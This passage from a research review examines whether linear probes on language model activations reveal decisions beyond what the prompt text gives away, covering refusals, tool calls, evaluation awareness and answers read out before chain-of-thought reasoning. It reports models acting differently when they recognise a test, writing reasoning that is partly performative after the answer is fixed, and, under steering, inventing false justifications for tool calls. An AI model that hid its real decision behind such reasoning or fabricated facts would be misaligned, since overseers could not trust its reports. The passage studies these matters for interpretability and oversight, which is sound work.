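| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |

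Always predicting "not correct" is right for 70.0% of the questions. The correctness probe reaches 82.4%, but the text baseline reaches 80.0%, so the probe's accuracy is weak evidence of self-knowledge. All three differences for correctness were within the variation between test folds.

The result for refusals is much stronger. All 147 refusals came on questions about events after the cutoff. Nearly all of those questions name a year, so a probe could have predicted many refusals by detecting recent dates. The last row compares refusals only with wrong answers to other questions about events after the cutoff, which removes that explanation, and the probe's lead grows.

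Part of this lead is unsurprising, because the best refusal probe read the final layer, where the first word of the response is linearly decodable by design, and nearly all refusals began with "As of". But probes from layer 16 onwards were almost as accurate for refusals overall, and in Gemma 2 2B the probe beat the text baseline by 16.3 points at layer 19, before the final layer.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the refusal probe's lead was only 2.2 points. That model refused 475 of the 487 later-event questions that it failed to answer correctly, so dates alone predicted its refusals well. On PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of general-knowledge questions, its refusal probe led by 18.4 and 25.4 points. Its correctness probe led by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. The correctness probe's lead is therefore small only for some models and questions.

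### Measuring what the activations add

Subtracting one accuracy from another can hide what the activations contribute. If a text classifier and a probe are both 90% accurate but make mistakes on different prompts, the difference is zero, yet a classifier with access to both inputs could beat either. *Conditional probing* (2021) therefore compares a classifier that has only the baseline features B with one that has B and the activations H. In the notation of usable information, with D for the decision, the activations contribute

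I_V(H → D | B) = H_V(D | B) − H_V(D | B, H)

Both classifiers have B, so the activations earn no credit for repeating what B already supplies.

A gain of a few points also means more when the baseline is already high. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) divides the gain by the headroom, the gap between what the baseline features determine and what the full input determines. The paper uses this ratio for numerical targets, but Kazei's accuracies are enough for a rough version. If the ceiling is 100%, the text baseline for refusals leaves 18.0 points of headroom, and the probe gains 7.4 of them (41%). For correctness on all questions, it gains 2.4 of 20.0 points (12%).

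### Subtracting a nuisance variable

Researchers can also try to remove the nuisance variable from the activations before they train the probe. For prompt length n, they fit a straight line to each coordinate of the activation,

x_j = a_j + b_j n + r_j

and train the probe on the remainders r_j, a procedure called residualisation. Di Cicco fitted the lines on the training prompts only and applied them to the test prompts. The AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842, so the probe did not depend on a linear effect of length for most of its performance. A curved effect of length would survive this treatment.

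To see how removal affects a real encoding of the decision, suppose that on the refusal dataset one coordinate is 1 when the model is going to refuse and 0 when it is going to answer. A regression of this coordinate on the presence of "weapon" predicts 0.9 for prompts with the word and 0.1 for prompts without it.

| Prompts | Number | Coordinate | Predicted from the word | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
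| Refused, with the word | 450 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Refused, without the word | 50 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answered, with the word | 50 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Answered, without the word | 450 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Every refused prompt has a positive remainder and every answered prompt has a negative one, so the decision is still perfectly decodable. A coordinate that recorded only the word would have a remainder of zero everywhere. However, for 900 of the prompts the two classes are now 0.2 apart instead of 1, and noise in real activations could easily hide a gap that small. A probe could therefore score lower after removal even if it never relied on the word.

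If "weapon" appeared in every refused prompt and in no other, the remainder would be zero even for the coordinate that encodes the decision. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They tested Qwen3-14B on 750 deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning problems, taking each type from a different benchmark. A probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. After they removed the linear effects of the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance for three classes.

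They concluded that format explained the whole separation. But benchmark and reasoning type coincide exactly in their data, so removing the benchmark's effect also removes the average difference between the types, whatever caused it. Accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model did encode the type of reasoning. The experiment shows that this dataset can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require each type of reasoning to appear in several formats.

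### Matched pairs and misleading cues

Better prompts can make such corrections unnecessary. Several groups have studied evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, with pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 such pairs. The prompts in each pair share a task and match in style, length and topic, but one is framed as a test and the other as a user's request. Matching rules out length and topic as explanations, but the words that mark the framing still differ, and a probe may learn those words.

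*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that probe directions from two framings of the same concept were far less aligned than directions from one framing on separate halves of the items. A set of pairs with a single framing may therefore produce a direction specific to that framing.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied a prompt's format separately from its purpose. The usual training set contrasts benchmark questions with chat messages. Devbunova matched the two for length, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B and then had another model rewrite the chat messages in benchmark formats, such as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluations. Rewriting the chat messages in a formal tone without changing their format had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to format rather than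 tone.

Training on all four combinations of format and purpose reduced the error on rewritten messages to 7.2%. This is weaker evidence for a general concept of evaluation than it seems, because the new probe may have learned to recognise the four groups of prompts. The test prompts came from the same groups as the training prompts, and all the conversational evaluation prompts came from one dialogue dataset.

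Choo and colleagues also tested their probes on 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer. In one, the user mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that answering requires looking up live data, but the request already contains the number. On these requests, the probes got all three properties right 58.2% to 62.3% of the time, compared with 35.9% to 38.6% for the text baselines and 12.5% for random guessing. The probes beat the best baseline by 20 to 24 points on these requests, compared with 7 to 9 points on the ordinary test.

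The surface cues that the baselines rely on therefore can't fully explain the probes' performance. But the probes' accuracy also fell by more than 30 points, so they probably use some of the same cues, unless these requests are harder for other reasons too. For Llama 3.1 8B, probe accuracy stayed at 97% on whether a request changes anything in the world, but fell to 67% on whether it needs processing. The labels also describe what a request needs, which may differ from what the model decides about calling a tool.

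### A stricter standard from contamination research

Researchers studying benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, have set a more demanding standard. They train a probe to separate suspect questions from questions the model has not seen. If the unseen questions are newer, they differ in topic and style, so a classifier can separate the two sets without querying the model. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, therefore requires that someone who sees only the text do no better than chance at telling the sets apart, and that the probe separate them by more than a declared set of surface features can.

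Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's proved unreliable. In simulations without contamination, enlarging the baseline from 96 features to 1,200 lowered its accuracy from 65.2% to 57.0%, because it had more weights to estimate from the same data. The false alarm rate rose from 3% to 99%. A TF-IDF classifier that uses thousands of words as features but is trained on only a few hundred prompts can make a probe look better than it is in the same way.

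Braun replaced the subtraction with a comparison of how accuracy changes across layers, and corrected it using a second comparison between two sets of unseen questions. On real models, the correction varied more than the test itself did by chance. Allowing for this raised the p-value of one apparently significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The method also detected no contamination even in models that researchers had deliberately contaminated. The standard is sound, but a test that meets it may be too weak to detect anything.

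### The model is itself a text-only classifier

Braun's requirement suits contamination because the text of a question need not reveal whether it was in the training data. Decisions are different. With greedy decoding, a copy of the model predicts the decision from the text with 100% accuracy, and no probe can beat that baseline. In terms of ordinary mutual information, with P for the whole prompt,

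I(H; D | P) = 0

The activations add no information about the decision once you know the prompt. A claim that a probe finds information "beyond the text" can therefore only mean that it finds information some limited classifier doesn't extract from the text.

A high text-only score doesn't show that the model doesn't encode the decision. Suppose a model refuses every prompt that contains "weapon" and no others. Checking for the word then predicts every refusal correctly, but the model still has to detect the word and turn it into a refusal, so its activations must encode the decision at some point. On such prompts, a successful probe can't show whether the model has already made the decision or has only detected the word.

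In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) studied labels that earlier researchers had derived from a model's own hidden layer, by measuring each activation along the direction of greatest variation and dividing the results into two groups. The layer therefore encodes the labels linearly and perfectly. Yet a linear probe on the averaged input embeddings (the token vectors before the first layer) also predicted the labels well, at least matching Llama 3.1 8B's predictions from examples in its prompt. Singh and colleagues concluded that the model's success was not evidence that it could access its own internal states.

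When a probe only matches the text baseline, its score gives no reason to think that the network has computed the decision rather than just retained the wording in its activations. Kazei argues that a refusal is the model's own decision, so the model must encode it somehow by the time it answers, whereas correctness is a relation between the answer and the world that the model need not represent at all. A tie therefore leaves open where and in what form the model encodes a refusal, but in the case of correctness it leaves open whether the model encodes it at all.

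Beating the baseline is evidence that the network has made some information more accessible than it is in the baseline's features, but that information may concern the prompt and not the decision. Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict how difficult human students had found each mathematics problem, which is not a fact about the model. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with the human scores, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for TF-IDF. Probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its success better than the human scores did at all three levels of reasoning effort, which is stronger evidence for something specific to the model. A similar check for decisions would train a probe on a second model's activations to predict the first model's decisions. If it did as well as the probe on the first model, that first probe would probably be detecting a property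 of the prompt that both models represent.

A probe that loses to the baseline has missed something in the prompt that predicts the label. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a model could choose correctly between two actions, but a probe for an intermediate step scored only 0.020 on a paired measure of accuracy, while a baseline using seven text features and the model's observed choice scored 0.195. *Before the Choice* warns against concluding that the model had no representation of the step, because a later check showed that the probe's design made it insensitive to the identity of the labels. A probe that loses may still find information that the text classifier misses, but detecting this requires a classifier that uses both the activations and the text.

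## How early can a decision be read from the activations?

When a model is about to answer "yes" or "no", its output layer guarantees that a linear readout of the choice exists. A probe that succeeds hundreds of tokens earlier, before the model has written any reasoning, is more informative because the output layer doesn't guarantee a readout there. Some researchers infer from such early success that the model decides first and that its written reasoning, or chain of thought, mostly justifies the decision.

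### Tool calls before the first reasoning token

Esakkiraja and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for tool calls. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call and on prompts from BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The BFCL prompts came from two parts of the benchmark, one in which a listed tool fits the request and one in which none does. The best probe on the last token before the reasoning had an AUROC above 0.90 for every combination of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three of the four. The strongest probes were in the middle to late layers.

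The AUROC dropped sharply about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered and came close to 1 at the last reasoning token. It showed the same dip and recovery in a separate test of GPT-OSS-20B.

The first and last probes made the same prediction on more than 80% of prompts, far above the 50% expected from two unrelated probes that each predict a tool call half of the time. The last probe matched the models' actual decisions almost perfectly. But on up to one prompt in five, the first probe predicted a different decision from the last. We can't tell from the agreement rate whether the first probe misread the activation or the reasoning changed the outcome.

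### What the prompts give away

Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text-only baseline, so wording could explain part of the early signal. The most obvious cue is an empty tool list. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, count 258 such prompts among the benchmark's 3,652. Suppose that a model never calls a tool on these prompts and otherwise follows the answer key, in which a tool call is wrong for 2,357 prompts. Then 10.9% of the negative examples are trivial, and a probe can rank all of them correctly. If its overall AUROC is 0.95, its AUROC on the remaining prompts is

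(0.95 − 0.109) / (1 − 0.109) = 0.944

Empty tool lists therefore explain very little of the score.

The origin of the other prompts is a bigger concern. Ross and colleagues started with human-written requests that a listed tool could fulfil, and kept them unchanged as the cases where a tool call is correct. A language model, Mixtral 8x22B, then wrote two variants of most requests, one that left out a detail the tool needs and one that asked for something related that the tool can't do. Since Mixtral wrote only the cases where a tool call is wrong, a probe that recognised its style could predict the correct response, and with it many of the model's decisions, even before the model had decided anything. The variants do rule out the possibility that the probe detects only the tool or the broad topic, since they share both with the original request.

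The BFCL prompts may be easier still. Ross and colleagues note that when no tool fits the request, the tools listed in that benchmark are often largely unrelated to it, so counting the words that the request shares with the tool descriptions might predict many decisions.

The mix of prompts is also hard to reconstruct. Esakkiraja and colleagues say that a model should answer about 12% of the When2Call examples directly, but the benchmark's own statistics list no such examples. This discrepancy doesn't affect the probe's labels, which are based on what the models did.

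Other work makes a general tool-call signal more plausible. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) used controlled comparisons between requests to isolate a tool-call vector, which transferred across tools, domains and forms of request. According to the paper, the long prompt that sets up an agent makes it tend to call a tool by default, and the content of a request can suppress that tendency. A direction that transfers this widely is unlikely to depend only on one dataset's style. It is still unknown how much of the AUROC on When2Call comes from such a direction.

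### Yes-or-no answers before step-by-step reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, also studied how early a model's answer can be read from its activations. They tested two Gemma 2 and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four yes-or-no tasks. The models judged whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from a short description, whether an action is socially acceptable and whether a statement about sports is plausible.

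Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activation at the final colon. The difference-of-means probe was trained on 500 examples and tested on another 500. The researchers shuffled whether A or B meant "yes", so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter. The AUCs below are for each model's best layer. The last column is the average change in the five models' accuracy when they reasoned before answering.

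| Task | Probe AUC, lowest to highest model | Change in accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 points |

Linear probes can predict the final answer almost perfectly before the reasoning begins on the two tasks where reasoning hardly helps, but much less accurately on logical deduction, where it helps most. Cox and colleagues conclude that models compute the logical deduction answers during the reasoning.

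The pattern is weaker than this suggests. Reasoning helps almost as much on sports as on logical deduction, yet probes do far better on sports. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gains the most from reasoning (24.2 points) and also has the highest AUC (0.878). A chain of thought can evidently be useful even when an early signal of the decision is readable.

The near-perfect scores come from predicting the model's own answers, whether right or wrong. Gemma 2 2B answered only 77.2% of the anachronism questions correctly, even with reasoning. If the model's errors were evenly spread and few of them were unreadable responses, a probe that tracked the correct answer perfectly would have an AUC of about 0.77 for the model's own answers. The actual AUC was 0.997.

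The probe may still have predicted the answer by detecting something in the input. One of the anachronism questions describes a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone, and a word like that could determine both the activation and the answer. Cox and colleagues do not report testing a classifier that sees only the text.

They also tested whether the models needed their reasoning, using 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 model-task pairs. Both exceptions were on the sports task, where Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32%.

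Replacing the reasoning with a similar text that implied the opposite answer had a larger effect. On anachronisms, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers, although the probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly. On social acceptability, where the probes were equally good, the models changed only 10% to 38%. A probe's AUC, even near 1, therefore doesn't measure how firmly a model holds its answer. Cox and colleagues describe the early answers as "held defeasibly", meaning contrary reasoning can override them.

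### "Implausible" rather than "my answer is A"

The same researchers doubt that models have a feature for "my answer to this question". They think the probes more likely find general concepts, such as "implausible" or "anachronistic", which determine the answer in the context of a particular question.

To check this, they multiplied each probe direction by the model's output matrix to see which words the direction favoured. The top words included "impossible" for anachronisms in several models, and "inappropriate", "unacceptable" and "prohibited" for social acceptability. Many of the other top words were fragments or nonsense, especially for Gemma 2 2B, so the check only weakly supports this interpretation.

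Cox and colleagues still consider it reasonable to call such a concept the "pre-committed answer" when its presence is enough for an observer to infer the answer. That is generous, because a model that represents a sentence as anachronistic has only assessed the sentence. To infer the answer, the observer must also assume that the question asks about anachronisms and that the model will answer according to its assessment. On these tasks, the assessment and the answer nearly always match. They would differ on prompts that asked whether the sentence was *free* of anachronisms. A probe for the concept would give the same reading for both versions of the question, while the reading from a probe for the answer would reverse.

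### Steering along the early direction

Both groups also added their probe directions to the activations to see whether the decision changed. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed their difference-of-means vector just before the reasoning. They added or subtracted it, multiplied by a strength α, on 100 held-out prompts for each direction. These are the shares of decisions that changed at the highest strength, with reasoning turned on:

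| Model and benchmark | α | Tool call removed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 12 | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 12 | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 12 | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 30 | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a direction of similar size that separates true from false in ProntoQA, a set of logic problems. This steering changed no decisions, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. A direction for something closer to the decision, such as "a listed tool matches this request", would have been a harder test.

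When steering induced a tool call, the models often invented a justification. One user wrote "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but after steering it set the volume to 100. Two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 of its induced calls on When2Call, and they found made-up facts, values or intentions in 53 of those.

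The vector came from the state before the reasoning, but the researchers added it throughout the prompt and at every generated token. A changed decision therefore doesn't show that the early state alone would have determined the outcome. Steering was also weaker when Qwen3-4B didn't reason. On When2Call, it removed 18% of tool calls and induced 29% without reasoning, compared with 49% and 62% with reasoning. If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, turning it off shouldn't make the decision harder to change, so the vector probably acts partly through the reasoning.

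Cox and colleagues compared their probe directions with random directions of equal length at right angles to them. The probe direction changed more answers for every model and task. Strong pushes along random directions often changed about half of the answers, as guessing would. The probe direction's advantage was largest in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, because random pushes affected these models less.

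The researchers argue that steering can't simply have broken the models' reasoning, because many steered responses built a coherent case on a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated correct facts and then drew the opposite conclusion. But much of the reasoning did deteriorate. In a random sample of 200 classified responses, the AI judge had labeled 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The researchers also acknowledge that they added the vector while the model was writing its answer, so it may have directly biased the choice of the final word.

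In GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model they tested, steering barely outperformed random directions, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9. They suggest that models trained to reason depend more on what they write and less on the early signal. Results from two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, are evidence against extending this explanation to reasoning models in general. However, those experiments used a different task, and GPT-OSS has a different architecture, which Esakkiraja and colleagues thought would need another steering technique.

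### Decisions that appear only after reasoning

An early signal can almost disappear under stricter controls. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) used Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without reasoning, to study an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Many of the silent examples came from ordinary dialogue, whereas the examples that called for speaking came from constructed scenarios, so a probe could have learned to recognise the source instead of the decision. Mendi and Bent therefore trained and tested probes within one family of scenarios at a time, chose layers using only the training data and compared the results with a TF-IDF classifier.

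| Position and model | Probe AUROC | Text-only AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning, original model | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| After reasoning, original model | 0.976 | 0.631 |
| Before answering, model fine-tuned to answer directly | 0.997 | 0.621 |

Before the reasoning began, the probe outperformed predictions from the text by less than the variation between test splits. Its AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 three quarters of the way through the reasoning and rose only at the end. The fine-tuned model's result shows that a linear probe at the end of the prompt can detect this decision when the next token will express it. That score is expected given how the output layer works, but it makes it less likely that the low score before reasoning was due to a faulty probe.

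The model's behaviour also supports this. At moments when it should have stayed silent, the original model spoke 98.9% of the time without reasoning and 23.2% of the time with it. Reasoning often led it to a different choice from the one it would have made immediately.

Before the model began reasoning, a probe on its activations identified which of five kinds of help the conversation called for with a balanced accuracy of 0.506, compared with about 0.29 for shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, the accuracy had fallen to 0.335. Mendi and Bent infer that the model first represents what kind of situation it faces and then works out what to do.

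The experiment within scenario families used only 196 examples and shortened conversations. On full conversations, the researchers found a modest early signal beyond the text, so they don't claim that the decision is always absent before reasoning.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, wrote puzzles in which every candidate answer appears once in the prompt and in the same role, so the wording doesn't give away the right one. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them when it wrote out its reasoning. A small probe at the end of the prompt predicted the model's eventual answer 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% for guessing. Separate probes on activations averaged over the prompt, including a nonlinear one with 6.3 million parameters, did no better on held-out puzzles. These probes could not predict the answer in advance when the problem couldn't be solved at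 a glance and its wording contained no clues.

### Probing while the model reasons

The dip and recovery that Esakkiraja and colleagues found also appears in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Its probes used activations from the prompt to predict properties of the coming response, such as its length, the animal in a story or the option a model would choose after an explanation. They beat chance on all six properties, including on datasets they weren't trained on. During generation, the accuracy of the probes for story animals and answer correctness fell in the middle of the response and rose again towards the end.

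Dong and colleagues interpret this as the model forming an overall plan, attending to local detail, and then returning to the plan. But they define planning as any non-trivial prediction of the response from the prompt's activations, and a request for a detailed essay predicts a long response whether or not the model plans. Their probes also had a hidden layer, so their success doesn't show that the information was linearly decodable. They leave open whether the model uses that information.

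The dip may have a simpler explanation. In the middle of a sentence, an activation mainly helps predict the next word. Information about the decision can stay in the activations at the end of the prompt, where attention can still retrieve it but a probe on the current token misses it. Dong and colleagues also applied probes trained at the start of the response to later positions, so a change in how the activations encode the decision could alone have lowered the scores.

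Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, provide some evidence for this explanation. They used probes to predict the multiple-choice answers of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, but attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each position and combine the activations accordingly, succeeded. The answer was therefore recoverable from the sequence but not reliably from any one token. An attention probe also computes more than a single weighted sum, so its success is weaker evidence that the model explicitly encodes the answer.

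The recovery at the end of the reasoning may also have little to do with a plan, because the probe was mostly detecting a name that the model was about to write. Han and colleagues aligned their puzzle data to the first point where a model's conclusion named its answer. Sixteen tokens before that point, the probe found the answer 18.2% of the time, which is chance. Its accuracy was 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after.

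To test this directly, they probed the token just before the model first mentioned a *wrong* candidate. Probes trained to predict the next mention were right 96.6% of the time, while probes trained on the same activations to predict the final answer were right 22.1% of the time, little better than the 18.6% expected by chance. Any probe placed late in the reasoning needs this kind of control. The problem is smaller before the reasoning begins, because the answer is usually many tokens away.

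The result doesn't hold everywhere. When Qwen3-8B answered questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, attention probes predicted its final answer much better than they predicted the next option it would mention. They beat a constant guess by 40 percentage points even before the model had referred to any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probes predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. Here the activations contained information about the model's own answer well before it appeared in the text.

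### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues compared questions from MMLU, which mostly test recall, with graduate-level science problems from GPQA-Diamond. Besides using the probe, they cut the model's reasoning short and forced it to answer. They also asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far indicated a final answer.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the reader of the text caught up much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the slopes of the probe's accuracy and the reader's was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. The researchers call the reasoning on easy questions "performative" because the model keeps working through the options after its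 answer has become predictable.

Even on MMLU, the probe stayed at least 90% confident in one option from start to finish in only 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses. The other responses contained more than twice as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals per step.

In one of them, the question was what a `print` statement produces in Python 3. The probe at first predicted the answer that would be correct in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe then switched to another answer. A confident reading partway through can therefore differ from the final decision.

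### A settled decision, a leaning or an input feature

A probe may predict a decision early because the model has already made it, because the model leans toward it but could still change course while reasoning, or because some feature of the input merely correlates with the outcome. Accurate prediction alone doesn't show which explanation is right. With greedy decoding, the prompt determines the final decision even if the model does a lot of useful reasoning first. For example, a model that writes out the steps of multiplying 48 by 73 may get the same product every time, and a probe could predict that the product will exceed 1,000 just by detecting two fairly large numbers.

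Here are three invented models, each of which calls a tool on half of its prompts. The probes all have an AUROC of 0.90.

| What the probe reads | Repeated runs of one prompt | Decision without reasoning | Probe accuracy where the input feature misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A settled decision, misread on 10% of prompts | all agree | same as with reasoning | about 90% |
| A leaning that reasoning overturns in 10% of runs | about nine in ten agree | the more common decision | about 90% |
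| An input feature that matches 90% of decisions | may agree or differ | may differ | 0% |

No single column is enough to show that the model decided early. Repeated runs may agree because it did, or because its reasoning reliably reaches the same result, as with the multiplication. Asking the model for an immediate decision distinguishes these cases, and testing the probe on prompts where the feature is misleading shows whether the probe depends on that feature.

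Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, came closest to the test with repeated runs. In four reasoning models, a probe on the first reasoning token predicted whether the final response would be a refusal, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.95. The probe may have relied on the wording of the prompt, which their text control can't rule out because it used only the first word of the reasoning. They then sampled eight chains of thought for each prompt, cut each one at several points and sampled eight final responses from each prefix.

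If q is the share of responses that are refusals after a given prefix, 4q(1 − q) is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. This measure averaged below 0.2 when the prefix included only the first fifth of the reasoning. Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the decision.

This measure doesn't show that the *prompt* had settled the decision. Suppose half of the prefixes for a prompt always lead to a refusal and the other half never do. The average of 4q(1 − q) is then 0, although the decision was completely open before the reasoning began. With p for the share of refusals over all prefixes of the prompt,

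4p(1 − p) = average of 4q(1 − q) + 4 × variance of q

The left side measures how open the decision was at the start. In this example it equals 1, and all of it comes from the variance between prefixes. The decision was already settled at the start only if the left side itself is near zero.

Comparisons with reasoning turned off suggest that many decisions are leanings that reasoning can change, at least for some prompts. In experiments by Ri and colleagues, the majority outcome differed with and without reasoning for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. For tool calls, *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found that turning reasoning on nearly eliminated unnecessary calls but increased the number of missed ones, whatever the style of the system prompt. Some of those decisions must have changed, although switching modes may alter a model's behaviour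 in ways unrelated to the content of its reasoning.

All three explanations still fit the tool-call result of Esakkiraja and colleagues. To test for an input feature, someone could have Mixtral paraphrase the human-written requests without changing what they ask for. If the AUROC stayed above 0.90, Mixtral's style couldn't explain it. The prompts where the probes before and after the reasoning disagree are the most useful for telling a settled decision from a leaning. If repeated runs of such a prompt sometimes end in a tool call and sometimes don't, the model had at most a leaning. If they always end the same way, and the model makes the same choice without reasoning, the early probe misread a settled decision.

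## Does the network use what the probe reads?

Even if a model has settled on a tool call before it starts to reason, the direction a probe finds may not be the one that later layers act on. An activation can hold several traces of the same decision, and a probe succeeds if it finds any of them. The network uses the information if altering it in the activations changes the output to match. For example, changing "tool" to "no tool" should stop the call without garbling the answer.

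### The decoder's dictum

Many neuroscientists assume that if they can decode information from neural activity, the brain represents that information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) named this assumption the decoder's dictum in *Decoding the Brain* and argued that it is false.

Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the argument for inferring what the brain represents from what a linear classifier can decode. If activity differs between two conditions, it carries information about them. If the brain represents that information in a code, some part of the brain must be able to decode it. Neurons can do a linear classifier's arithmetic, so the brain can presumably read whatever the classifier can. Ritchie and colleagues reject this last step, calling linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because a classifier uses any combination of signals that separates the conditions, whether or not the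 brain relies on it.

Their main example is V1, where neurons respond to edges of particular orientations. Classifiers can tell from a brain scan which orientation a person is looking at. V1 does represent orientation, as the dictum implies, but the classifiers may not be reading the orientation code. Each measurement averages over a cube of tissue more than 2 mm wide, which is too coarse to resolve the columns of neurons that code for orientation. Some researchers think the classifiers work because each cube happens to cover slightly more of some columns than others. Others think the classifiers pick up a large-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the outer edges of the stimulus.

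Higher probe accuracy doesn't show that a network uses the information being read. The brain area V5, or MT+, specialises in motion, yet in one experiment classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5.

A probe on a language model reads the same numbers that the next layer receives, without the blurring of a brain scan. It can still pick up information that later components don't use, because nothing makes its weights match theirs.

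A decision probe's ability to predict behaviour is some evidence that the network uses what the probe reads, but it isn't conclusive. Ritchie and colleagues agree that a link to behaviour helps. In one study, people had to tell shapes apart while researchers scanned their brains. The researchers could decode shape category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, but decoding succeeded on correct trials and failed on incorrect ones only in the lateral occipital cortex. The information in the early areas apparently didn't drive the answers. But a region can also carry information that reliably correlates with what the brain uses, and so predicts behaviour, without the brain using that information.

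Ritchie and colleagues propose replacing the classifier with a psychological model of how people use the information. Psychologists can ask people how similar various pictures are, arrange the pictures so that similar ones lie close together, and predict choices or reaction times from the distances. If distances between patterns of neural activity predict the same behaviour, the arrangement of the patterns matters as well as their separability. In two studies that Ritchie and colleagues cite, people responded faster to pictures whose activity lay further from a classifier's boundary, as a standard model of perceptual decisions predicts. They think such results show what direction research should take but don't yet establish what the brain represents.

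The closest equivalent for a language model is to check whether a probe's score tracks the size of the logit margin, or the share of repeated runs that end in a tool call. This test is stricter than checking accuracy, but a direction that only correlates with the one the network uses could still pass. With a language model, researchers can also change the activation and rerun the rest of the network.

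### A perfect probe on a direction the output ignores

Suppose a model's activations include two numbers. The first, x₁, measures how strongly the model favours a tool call, and the second, x₂, records whether the user asks for live data. The model calls a tool whenever x₁ is positive, and no later component uses x₂.

| Prompt | Activation (x₁, x₂) | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 3) | tool |
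| B | (1, 3) | tool |
| C | (−1, −3) | no tool |
| D | (−2, −3) | no tool |

A probe with weights (0, 1) and a threshold of zero classifies all four prompts correctly, but changing x₂ never changes the decision. The probe works because users in this dataset ask for live data exactly when the model calls a tool. On a prompt with activation (1, −3), the model would call a tool but the probe would predict that it wouldn't.

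Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, describe the same problem as one of cross-cut categories. In their thought experiment, a neuroscientist trains a classifier to distinguish brain activity for pictures of living and non-living things. A second neuroscientist finds the data without the labels, notices that every living thing pictured is small and every non-living thing is large, and trains an equally good classifier for size. The data can't show which category the activity represents. More varied pictures would separate these two categories, but Gessell and colleagues note that some third category might still coincide with either of them.

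A trained probe usually combines numbers the model uses with numbers it doesn't. The difference-of-means direction for these four prompts is (3, 6), which puts twice as much weight on x₂ as on x₁. Adding it to prompt C gives (2, 3), and the model calls a tool. Only the 3 added to x₁ causes this change, but a researcher who interpreted the direction as "the user wants live data" might conclude that the model's decision depends on whether the user wants live data.

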